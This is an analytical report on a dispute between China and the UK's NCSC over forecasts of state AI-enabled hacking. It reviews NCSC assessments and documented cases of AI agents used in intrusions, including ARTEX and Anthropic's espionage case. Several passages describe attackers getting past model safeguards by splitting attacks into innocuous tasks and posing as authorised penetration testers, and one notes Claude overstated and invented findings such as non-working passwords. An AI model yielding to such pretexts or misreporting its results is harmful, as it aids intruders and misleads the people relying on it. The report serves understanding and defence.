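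Xiao is a software specialist, but the remarks Guo and Li quote are almost entirely political. He did not dispute the NCSC's technical argument that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack.

### The question put to Mao and the British text

Mao was responding to a reporter's summary of the review. The summary left out the words "Russia, and other nation states", which appear in the sentence Constantin quotes, and merged the forecast with the review's description of Chinese cyber activity as a whole.

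Chinese state media had more accurate information before Mao spoke. In their article of 3 November, Guo and Li cited the Guardian for the claim that "countries including China" would use AI routinely, and the Independent for the separate claim that Chinese activity was the most sophisticated challenge. By the next afternoon, Global Times' account of the question left out the other countries. Its English version did, however, describe China as the challenge, which is closer to the British meaning than the ministry's version.

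The Chinese question also contained smaller changes. The NCSC's "routinely" became "frequently" (频繁), and its "challenge" became a "threat" (威胁). The ministry's English version uses "routinely" and "challenge", as well as the NCSC's unusual term "AI-cyber", so its translators had probably looked at a British text or an English news report. That makes it more surprising that they attached the phrase about sophistication to the wrong claim.

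Horne's speech only partly explains the mistake. One sentence in it linked the phrase to China's use of AI, but that sentence did not include the forecast of routine use by 2028, so the ministry's version does not match the speech either.

Most of Mao's objection still holds after the correction. Her answer did not repeat the phrase about sophistication, so it does not depend on it. Her complaint about evidence still applies, because adding Russia to the forecast gives the public no more reason to believe the part about China. If anything, her proposal for rules at the United Nations makes more sense when the forecast covers several states.

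Her charge that Britain wants to suppress Chinese AI is weaker because that motive would not explain why the NCSC named Russia in the same sentence, or why the summary of its press release attributes the problem to "tech on the cheap" in British organisations and does not mention China.

However, the reporter also left out Horne's sentence on China's intent and position, which was the British claim most clearly about China. Mao could have objected to that claim more strongly than to the forecast, because it singles out China and attributes a hostile purpose to it.

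## Whether the British forecast lacks evidence

Any forecast about 2028 is speculative, because nobody can observe 2028 yet, but it lacks evidence only if the forecaster has no good reason for it. Mao did not distinguish between the two complaints. The British claim is speculative, but that isn't much of a criticism. It is harder to tell whether the NCSC had good reasons, because it publishes few of them, so outsiders have to rely heavily on how its earlier AI forecasts have turned out.

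### Attacks, capabilities and predictions

The right standard of proof depends on what a government is claiming. If Britain says that China carried out an attack, it needs evidence that the attack happened and evidence linking it to the Chinese state. Intruders leave traces, such as malicious files and the addresses of the servers they used, and security companies that hold similar traces can check the claim. According to The Independent's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK after record surge*, the NCSC and its allies exposed a network of 260,000 hijacked devices in September 2024, which they said was run by a China-linked company called Integrity Technology Group. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries accused three more Chinese technology companies of a global hacking campaign. Outsiders can look for infected devices, but it is much harder for them to confirm that a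 company was working for the government, since that often depends on secret intelligence.

Attributions that cover many incidents at once are even harder to check. The Record reported that Horne said in April 2026 that hostile governments were now behind most of the nationally significant incidents. That claim, like his June figure of 75% for infrastructure, sums up dozens of separate judgements, and China cannot dispute any of those judgements without a list of the incidents.

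A claim about a state's capability needs a demonstration, such as a past case of the state doing the same thing or a test of the tools. Testing an AI model shows what it can do, but not which governments have access to it or would know how to use it.

A claim about what a state will do by a certain date cannot be proved in the same way. A forecaster can at most offer a good argument, for instance that the state already does something similar and would gain from doing more of it. If governments needed the same proof for forecasts as for attributions, they could not publish any forecasts. Chinese officials look ahead in the same way. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the Chinese Communist Party's top intelligence official had voiced concerns about AI similar to those of the Five Eyes.

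Horne's claim that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure is about the present, so evidence for it could already exist, but most of that evidence would be in Chinese military or intelligence files. An intercepted order would count as evidence, as would hidden Chinese access to a British waterworks that holds nothing worth spying on.

### Why the NCSC publishes so little

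The NCSC has an obvious reason to keep the classified part of its evidence secret. If Britain published an intercepted message, the senders would learn that someone was listening and switch to another channel. Companies also tend to share details of a breach only in confidence, because they worry about customers and lawsuits. So the lack of published evidence does not suggest that the NCSC has none, or that the evidence it has is good.

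This defence doesn't cover the academic and open sources that the NCSC also uses, because they are already public. The NCSC cited no studies or particular incidents in its 2024 and 2025 assessments, and it did not rate the quality of the evidence behind each judgement. It could easily have named the public material, which would have let readers check some of its reasoning, so Mao's complaint is fair on this point.

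Outsiders cannot check China's intent, and publishing a reading list would not help much. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC rated the intent of all "highly capable state threat actors" as high, without naming any of them. Nobody without access to the classified material can tell whether Horne's statement about China reflects new intelligence or only applies that general rating to the state the NCSC considers most capable.

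### The assessment of January 2024

In the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, analysts looked two years ahead. They assumed that there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. They divided attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each group at different stages of an attack. On their scale, plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift":

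| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less skilled hackers for hire, opportunists, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, passwords and other trickery | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
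| Moving through a network once inside | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The least skilled attackers stood to gain most from better phishing, because AI would remove the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal a message as fake. The analysts thought AI could produce malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good examples. They saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had collected enough of these examples, another judgement that outsiders cannot verify.

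### The assessment of May 2025 and the record so far

In the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the analysts moved the emphasis from phishing to vulnerabilities. They also warned that "Technical surprise is likely", a sensible caution that gives them an excuse for almost any miss. The main judgements in the two assessments, with the position in early December 2026, are:

| Judgement | Probability term | Since then |
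|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Serious incidents in Britain rose, but AI's share is unknown |
| 2024: AI will make studying and tricking victims more effective and harder to detect | Almost certain | The NCSC reported such use in 2025, without measuring the effect |
| 2024: Only attackers with good data, expertise and money will manage sophisticated uses | Highly likely | Hard to check from outside |
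| 2024: Attackers will achieve the more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | Apparently right that they would not |
| 2024: Better access through AI will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | Plausible, but hard to separate from other causes |
| 2025: AI will increase the frequency and intensity of threats | Almost certain | Serious incidents in Britain fell the following year |
| 2025: The most significant development will be AI that helps to find and exploit vulnerabilities | Highly likely | Discoveries surged in 2026, but attacks did not |
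| 2025: AI hacking tools will spread to more states and other attackers | Highly likely | Plausible, but hard to measure |
| 2025: Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Still open |
| 2025: Attackers will develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Still open, but two models have done something close to it in a test |

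The forecasts of more attacks are the easiest to compare with figures, but AI's role in any increase is the hardest to establish. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of operations would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. By that test, the jump in nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025 confirmed the forecast. The most serious of these, the "highly significant" incidents, rose by half to 18, and Jarnecki took this as a sign that the threat was growing faster than Britain's defences. But by the same test, the drop the next year counts against the forecast. The test is poor whether incidents rise or fall, because measuring what AI added would require a comparison with a world in which hackers had no AI.

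The NCSC did better on vulnerabilities. It identified them as the main area to watch about a year before software companies began to fix flaws at record rates. HSToday, an American news site on homeland security, reported that the NCSC repeated this judgement in its 2025 annual review and connected 29 incidents with three flaws, one of them in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Those incidents show that individual flaws can do a lot of damage, but not that AI was involved. But Martin wrote in September 2026 that no comparable rise in cyber attacks had followed the record patching since June, and found the position much the same in November.

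The judgement on automation, which implies a chance of about 30%, now looks the weakest. On 1 December 2026, Haigh (2026) wrote on the NCSC's blog, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network in which the institute had planted no flaw. The institute says that it turned off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test was therefore easier than a real attack and does not prove the judgement wrong, but the estimate now seems too low. If this was a mistake, the NCSC underestimated AI, which counts against the view that the agency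 habitually exaggerates.

The NCSC is often the main source of evidence for its own forecasts about how hackers use AI. A foreword to its annual review (NCSC, 2024) said criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, within a year of the forecast that they would. In the 2025 review, the NCSC wrote that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Independent quotes its list of uses: avoiding detection, studying targets, processing stolen data, tricking people into giving access, and helping to find and exploit flaws. These uses closely match the earlier forecasts, but this is not an independent check, because the NCSC is confirming its own forecasts with evidence it does not publish. AI companies have separately documented some cases, which makes the 2025 statement more believable.

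The statement also weakens one Chinese objection. Guo and Li wrote that the NCSC had "groundlessly alleged" that countries including China would start using AI routinely in cyber attacks. By then the NCSC had been saying publicly for a year that groups linked to China were using it. The 2028 forecast was a fairly modest extension of that claim, so whether it was groundless depends mainly on whether the claim about 2025 was true.

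### What a score can show

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, which is (p − o)², where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If "highly likely" counts as 0.85, the middle of its range, the NCSC will score 0.0225 if such a forecast comes true and 0.7225 if it doesn't.

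The gap between these scores is large, but one outcome proves little. Suppose a sceptic put the chance of routine use by 2028 at 60%. If it happened, the sceptic's score would be 0.16, which is worse than the NCSC's, even though both expected it to happen. The result would favour the NCSC's figure by only 0.85 to 0.60, or about 1.4 to 1. If it did not happen, the result would favour the sceptic's figure by 0.40 to 0.15, or about 2.7 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still far from conclusive.

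Even twenty independent forecasts would leave some doubt about how accurate the NCSC's "highly likely" forecasts are. If they come true 85% of the time, the chance of at least 14 out of 20 being right is about 98%. If they come true only 70% of the time, the chance is still about 61%. The 2024 and 2025 assessments contain only about fifteen judgements at this level, many of which overlap, and few are precise enough to score.

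The "almost certain" judgements do not help much either, because some were very safe, such as the prediction that AI would improve phishing. An agency can score very well on average by making safe predictions and still be unreliable on hard questions, such as what another government intends.

### The meaning of "routinely"

Nobody can judge whether the 2028 forecast has come true without knowing what "routinely" means. It could mean in most operations, or in a few operations every month. The NCSC does not appear to have published a threshold.

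On a loose reading, the forecast had already come true when the NCSC made it. If groups linked to China and Russia were using language models for all the tasks listed in the 2025 review, the chance that they would use AI routinely by 2028 was surely well above 90%. The NCSC's choice of "highly likely" suggests that its analysts meant something more demanding, perhaps AI agents that carry out much of an intrusion on their own, though they may just have been cautious.

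The date is also vague. "By 2028" would normally mean before 2028 begins, but the NCSC wrote "within two years" in the headline of its press release, which allows until November 2028. AI is developing fast enough that the ten-month difference could matter.

Even if the forecast had a clear threshold and date, evidence would be hard to get. Investigators can't tell from a well-written phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, and a hacker who runs an open-weight model on a private server leaves no record with an AI company. The NCSC would probably have to announce the result itself, relying partly on classified sources, and China would have no more reason to accept the result than the forecast.

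A more useful forecast would describe something that outsiders could observe. For example, the NCSC could have predicted that by the end of 2028, Britain or an ally would publish technical evidence of AI agents in at least five intrusions that it attributes to Chinese state-linked groups. The result would depend on what governments chose to publish as well as on what hackers did. But if the evidence had not appeared by then, China could fairly say that the forecast had failed.

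### Warning and accusation

The best British answer to Mao is that forecasting is part of a defence agency's job. A water company may need years to replace old equipment, so a warning issued only after proof of an attack would come too late. In January 2024 the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would make it harder to patch systems before attackers reached them. An organisation that sped up its patching then was better prepared for the surge in vulnerabilities discovered in 2026. Had the forecast been wrong, relatively little of that effort would have been wasted, since faster patching also protects against ordinary criminals.

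This argument justifies the warning better than it justifies naming China. The NCSC gave much the same warning in its 2024 and 2025 assessments without naming any country as an attacker. Saying that a government "highly likely" intends to use AI against another country's infrastructure still accuses it of a hostile plan, despite the probability term. If the police publicly described someone as "highly likely" to be planning a burglary, that person would reasonably ask for the grounds, even if the police had good reasons to keep their informants secret.

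Naming a state does have some practical value, because operators who expect state hackers have to search for intruders doing no visible harm. Such hackers may stay silent in a network for years, whereas a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to demand money. The NCSC could make such a warning more useful by publishing the signs to look for, as agencies often do when they attribute attacks. This would also give China something specific to answer.

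## What is known of AI use by hackers linked to the Chinese state

Microsoft published a detailed account of Chinese hackers using AI two weeks before Mao called the British forecast speculation on 4 November 2026, and CrowdStrike, an American security company, published its own six days before. Mao had no need to answer them, because the reporter had not mentioned either and the forecast was about 2028. But the two accounts are among the best public evidence on whether state-linked groups already do what the NCSC expects them to do.

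Investigators can discover a hacker's use of AI in several ways. An AI company can read what its customers type. A security company can examine victims' systems, where a burst of varied requests within a few minutes suggests the use of software agents. Some hackers leave their servers open to the internet with their instructions to the model still on them, which gives investigators the fullest picture, but only of careless hackers.

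### The first reports

The earliest public account came from Microsoft and OpenAI in February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company's analysts watched servers used by known hackers and passed what they saw to OpenAI, which could then look for the same people among its users. Two of the five groups the companies named were Chinese. They wanted help with routine research, translation and coding.

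In October 2025 OpenAI said it had closed more China-linked accounts, whose users had asked for help with phishing messages and hacking programs. It saw no sign that its models had given these users new abilities.

### Anthropic's espionage case

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a much more ambitious use. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and called it Chinese and state-sponsored. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, closed the accounts, and alerted victims and the authorities. It could confirm only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

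The hackers had built software that split an attack into small tasks and gave each to a separate copy of Claude. Most of the tasks looked innocent on their own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the network, looked for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and reported back. After a person approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords, explored further and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy, but people made the final decision on what to take.

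Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database and a person took five to twenty minutes to review the results. In both examples, the person accounted for at most about 14% of the working time.

Several security researchers doubted the attack was as autonomous as this sounds. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the hackers were not inventing anything new.

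Anthropic's own account gives the sceptics some support. The estimate is based on the number and speed of requests, and by that measure an old-fashioned scanning program also does nearly all the work. People still made the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and what to steal. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check the results. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted that checking, or the time the hackers spent building their software.

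The Chinese connection is even less well supported, because Anthropic published no evidence for it. The company did not explain how it had identified the group, and it released no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own. Anthropic could see every request to Claude, so its account is much more reliable on what the model did than on who was using it.

### OpenAI and Google in 2026

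In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had sought help with covert influence campaigns. The campaigns were meant for propaganda and intimidation rather than hacking, so the case has little bearing on the British forecast.

A more relevant report, published by Google the same month, described how APT31, a group that Western governments link to China's Ministry of State Security, had asked Google's Gemini model to play a security expert, analyse flaws and plan tests against targets in the United States. Gemini gave advice, but people still had to carry out the attacks. This fits Microsoft's statement in spring 2026 that most malicious use of AI consisted of producing text, code or media, while people kept control of targets and decisions.

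By November Google's assessment had changed. According to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026), Google concluded that both state hackers and criminals were increasingly using multi-agent frameworks, software in which several AI agents divide up a task and share their results. This conclusion was about hackers in general, so it supports the NCSC's view of the technology more than its view of China.

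### Taiwan and DeepSeek in the summer of 2026

Three cases from the summer involve Chinese hackers more directly, but the link to the state varies a great deal.

In June, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack programs and the operators' logs. The operators had used Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework attack programs and write phishing pages, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). They had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and attacked companies in Taiwan, which suggests spying. But they had also stolen administrators' passwords through a payment platform, which looks more like crime. The "Chinese actors" in the article's title could be spies or criminals, and the servers' location doesn't identify them because anyone can rent a server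 in Hong Kong.

In August the Israeli company Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government that it considered nearly autonomous (summarised in Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). Dream found that over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. The attackers had told the model, which Dream could not identify, that the operation was an authorised test.

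Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken into government systems but did not say who was responsible. Some of the press blamed China anyway. The summary of TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* stated as fact that China had launched the attack. China is an obvious suspect because its hackers often spy on Taiwan, but that does not establish that it was responsible.

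In the third case, TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that studies hacking groups, found that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing routine tasks to AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The article adds that the groups used DeepSeek and other open-source models to study targets and develop malware. TeamT5's chief analyst said DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails".

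TeamT5's figure is the closest thing to a direct measurement of what AI does for Chinese state-linked groups, but the groups may have attacked more often because they had more staff or new orders. TeamT5 is based in Taiwan and mainly sees attacks on Taiwan and its neighbours, so the figure may not apply to Britain.

### ARTEX and its first users

Most of the later cases involve ARTEX, a Chinese-made framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. The user gives it a target and a goal. One AI agent plans the next step, others carry it out with ordinary hacking tools, and the results go into a shared record that guides the next plan. ARTEX works with AI models from any company but is not a model itself, so a report that mentions ARTEX and one that mentions DeepSeek may be describing two parts of the same system.

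A Chinese developer put the AI tool ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and it won a contest run by the Chinese company Baidu in September, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026). Within weeks, hackers were using it against South Korean banks. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) confirmed that the attackers had stolen data but did not connect them with any state.

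The next day the developer stopped publishing the code, but GitHub users had already made more than 12,000 copies. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) names the developer as the engineer Li Puhua. Li said that ARTEX was meant for learning, research and authorised testing, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. When reporters asked Mao about the attacks, she denied any knowledge of them. None of these accounts suggests that the Chinese state commissioned ARTEX.

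The South Korean case also shows how Chinese clues could easily mislead an investigator into blaming Beijing. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), Seongsu Park of the security company Zscaler studied the attacker's workspace. The attacker spoke Chinese, used a Chinese framework, and had one Chinese model, DeepSeek, examine each target and another, GLM, check DeepSeek's work. But the attacker also used American AI tools and was apparently after money.

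The strongest claim about the framework's autonomy comes from the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group that reports software flaws and was a victim in September. It said that an AI agent acting on its own had used ARTEX to go from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes, exploiting two previously unknown flaws. The agent made more than 450,000 requests in the process. The NCSC mainly expected faster attacks on known flaws, but if the institute is right, ARTEX users can do more than that.

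### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

On 21 October Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-0940 of using ARTEX since September to attack hundreds of organisations worldwide. The group has been active since 2021 and mostly steals data. Its recent targets included defence, energy, finance, government and semiconductor organisations, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026).

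The most serious attack went through ConnectWise, an American company whose Cloud Backup service needs broad access to copy its customers' Microsoft 365 data. Storm-0940 obtained the service's credentials and could then enter customers' systems without any user's password. The group used ARTEX to sign in to many customers' systems quickly, look around, and in some cases change the settings so that it could return later.

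Microsoft said that in several attacks the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. It also said that most of the targeting failed but that the group still gained lasting access at "many organizations". It did not say how many. Neither Kapko nor Greig explains how the group obtained the ConnectWise credentials that made the later steps possible, so AI may have had no part in obtaining them.

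Microsoft's most quoted figure may combine the sign-in rate from a failed campaign with the number of tenants reached in a successful one. Microsoft said that Storm-0940 had reached more than 2,250 tenants, meaning customers' separate areas of its cloud, at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. But Kapko gives 2,900 per minute as the peak of an earlier campaign, in which the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. That campaign made more than 151,000 attempts, all of which failed. About 98% of the responses were lockouts, so the agents were mostly trying accounts that were already locked. At the peak rate, the attempts would have taken about 52 minutes, but the campaign lasted four days.

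Microsoft connected the two attacks through internet addresses. One address that ConnectWise shared with investigators exactly matched that of the machine behind the password guessing. This is good evidence that the same people carried out both attacks, but it doesn't show whether they work for China, and neither Kapko nor Greig reports any evidence that does. Microsoft had, however, called Storm-0940 a Chinese group as early as 2024, so the claim was not new.

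Other companies confirm parts of Microsoft's account. The security company Huntress documented the ConnectWise attack before Microsoft named a culprit. Wiz, a cloud security company, found an attacker using ARTEX against other software suppliers, with the same infrastructure and methods. This supports Microsoft's account of the attacks but adds less to the case against China, because Wiz described the activity as overlapping with a group that Microsoft had defined.

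### CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek

CrowdStrike's researchers published two sets of findings in October on hackers who used DeepSeek. The first, which WIRED reported on 21 October, covered four groups active between May and August. Only one worked in Chinese, so these findings provide little evidence about the Chinese state. The others worked in Russian, in Indonesian, and in Spanish and English. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's models, and often got past the safeguards by claiming to be authorised testers.

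The second set is the most informative public case. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, says that a group the company calls Vapor Panda ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike could not identify. The server that controlled the agents was sometimes open to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered records of the agents' actions and the instructions people had given them.

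The campaign began on 17 October. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries on several continents and American defence, semiconductor and nuclear companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine of the targeted organisations. It said they had broken deeply into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and had compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East.

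CrowdStrike counted nine compromises among more than 200 targets, a success rate below 5%, though the true number may be higher because CrowdStrike could only count what it saw. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) also gives nine. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives 140 compromised targets in its headline, which is hard to reconcile with nine. The larger number may include targets where the agents found a way in but did nothing further.

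A human operator was clearly in charge, giving the agents orders in Chinese and stepping in at important moments. At a Greek government body, the operator supplied a 2022 file of authentication keys that nobody had replaced, and the agents used it to read officials' email. A newcomer with a free copy of ARTEX would probably not have had such a file. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) fairly describes the campaign as one person "mostly steering, not typing" while directing a hierarchy of agents.

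CrowdStrike thought the group was probably using ARTEX to gain more access in less time rather than for a new kind of mission, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). In one intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. That is roughly a billion words, though many of them were presumably the same material read repeatedly.

Neither CrowdStrike nor BleepingComputer, a technology site that covered the report, cited confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike also said the operators had told the agents to look for computers without its Falcon security software, a detail that makes its own product look good.

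### More groups and a second Chinese tool

On 25 November, three weeks after Mao's answer, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the framework. Microsoft judges Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon to be Chinese state groups. Storm-0940 is the group from the ConnectWise attack, and Storm-3358 is the name for the attacker of the South Korean banks. Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean.

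Salt Typhoon is the most important group on the list. American agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, without any reported help from AI. If a group that capable has adopted ARTEX, AI agents are useful to elite hackers as well as beginners. But Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, names no victims and reports no results from Salt Typhoon's use of ARTEX. He quotes Microsoft as saying that the framework "does not introduce new attack techniques" and does not hide its activity by default, which makes it an odd choice for long-term covert spying.

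By then the framework had spread well beyond these groups. The FBI had warned that criminals and states were using it, and at least one Chinese company was selling access to a version. Arete, which helps organisations recover from attacks, was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be running copies. American newspapers reported that hackers had used ARTEX against the CIA and two other intelligence bodies. According to Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon*, campaigns linked to ARTEX had also targeted the European Commission and 123 Reg, a British company that registers website names. These reports do not name the attackers.

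CyberStrikeAI, a second Chinese-made framework, was in the news at the end of November. The Chinese security company ThreatBook had bought it in September and withdrew the open-source version after hackers abused it, as The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026) reports. CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX are separate programs, but both automate penetration tests with AI agents, and copies of both still exist. The Russian company Kaspersky had found attackers using CyberStrikeAI against schools or universities in Africa and Latin America.

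Reports in early December of a Chinese framework for largely autonomous attacks can refer to either ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI. Trent's article of 2 December is about ARTEX and draws on CrowdStrike's October research, so it adds no new case. CyberStrikeAI was withdrawn after a separate series of attacks. Swiss and Italian authorities had warned about both programs the week before, along with several others.

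### How strong the link to the Chinese state is

The companies use different words for the connection with China, and the public grounds for it vary even more:

| Case | Description of the attackers | Public grounds for the link | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | "State-sponsored" | None | About 30 targets, "a handful" of successes |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | "Chinese hackers" in the press, nobody named by the ministry | Mainly the choice of target | At least 85 accounts |
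| TeamT5's groups, 2026 | "State-affiliated" | Not reported | Attacks more than doubled |
| Storm-0940, 2026 | "China-state aligned" | Not reported | Over 2,250 tenants reached, unknown number compromised |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | "China-nexus" | Chinese orders, Chinese time, choice of targets | Over 200 targets, nine confirmed |
| Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, 2026 | "State-sponsored" | For Salt Typhoon, earlier findings by American agencies | Not reported |

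"State-sponsored" implies that a government pays or otherwise supports the hackers. "Aligned" can mean only that their work suits its interests, and "nexus" is even vaguer. A contractor who steals data and then looks for an official buyer could fit either of the last two terms. None of the three terms is proof that anyone in Beijing ordered a particular attack.

Vapor Panda likely has a state customer, because its targets included foreign and interior ministries, whose files are useful to an intelligence service but to few criminals. The Chinese-language orders make China the most likely state. The language and timestamps prove little by themselves, since a criminal in China would leave the same traces and a careful spy from another country could fake them.

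Use of ARTEX or DeepSeek is very weak evidence of who carried out an attack. North Korean groups also use ARTEX, and anyone can download DeepSeek's open-weight models. In the Anthropic case, the alleged Chinese spies used an American model.

### The limits of company reporting

Nearly all of these companies gain from alarming news. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Anthropic used its report to argue that defenders need AI such as Claude. This gives them reason to choose dramatic cases and numbers, but inventing a case would be much riskier, since customers and competitors can check much of what they publish. They also reported facts that weakened their own stories. Anthropic wrote about Claude's fabrications, and Microsoft said most of Storm-0940's attempts had failed.

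It is now beyond reasonable doubt that hackers have used AI agents in real attacks. The finding is more credible because it does not come only from Americans. Israel's Dream, Taiwan's TeamT5, Russia's Kaspersky, and the Swiss and Italian authorities, which have no commercial interest in the matter, all reached it from different evidence. They agree far less about whether the Chinese state is involved. Kaspersky and the two European authorities did not blame China in the warnings that The Hacker News describes, and Taiwan's ministry named no one. The case for state involvement still comes mainly from a few American companies and one Taiwanese one.

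The AI use that the companies cannot see probably matters more than their exaggerations. American AI companies publish reports about misuse of their models, but Lee writes that the makers of Chinese models do not. CrowdStrike learned about Vapor Panda's methods through an open server, and it found the four groups in the WIRED story the same way. More disciplined hackers may use AI just as much without appearing in any report, so the public cases probably understate how common the practice is and may make it look clumsier than it is.

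### Whether this is already routine

Reports by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft broadly support the NCSC's 2025 statement that groups linked to China were already using language models. The forecast had therefore probably come true in the loosest sense of "routinely".

On a stricter reading, the groups would have to use AI agents regularly to carry out large parts of their intrusions. In the public cases, five named groups did so at least once: GTG-1002, Storm-0940, Vapor Panda, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon. Companies choose their own names for groups, so some of these may be the same people, but Microsoft treats three of them as distinct, so there are at least three. Storm-0940 used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations over about two months, which seems to count as regular use by one group. CrowdStrike had not seen Vapor Panda use AI-driven tools before October's campaign.

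Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether AI agents take part in most Chinese operations, because no company publishes a count of the operations without AI. But ARTEX was less than five months old at the end of November, and Microsoft was already listing several Chinese groups among ARTEX's users. At that pace, the British forecast of routine use by 2028 looks cautious, and Mao's complaint of speculation is hard to sustain against it.

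The cases are much weaker evidence for Horne's claim that China intends to use AI against British infrastructure. The aim in almost all of them was to steal information. The July attackers in Taiwan turned to energy companies, and Vapor Panda's targets included telecommunications providers, but neither Dream nor CrowdStrike reported an attempt to switch anything off. The only British target in these accounts is 123 Reg, and no one has publicly blamed China for that attack.

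## Which states are best equipped for AI-assisted hacking

Horne called China the state "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure. Xiao told Global Times that the West was ahead in turning AI into a weapon. Horne and Xiao were comparing different groups of states, so both can be right.

Horne was presumably ranking only the states that might attack Britain. If he meant all states, he was almost certainly wrong, since the United States has better AI models than China and GCHQ knows British networks better than a foreign agency could. Neither is likely to sabotage British infrastructure. Guo and Li also limited the claim to attacks on Britain when they summarised it as China being "best placed to launch AI-powered cyberattacks on Britain". But they answered it with evidence about American and British abilities, which is relevant only if the ranking includes Britain and its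 allies.

Horne had already called China a "peer competitor in cyberspace" in the text of his Glasgow speech in April, according to SC Media's *China emerges as ‘peer competitor in cyberspace,’ UK NCSC head warns*, which described this as a significant escalation. The phrase puts China level with the West rather than ahead of it. It also covers hacking as a whole, where a country can be a peer even if its AI models are behind.

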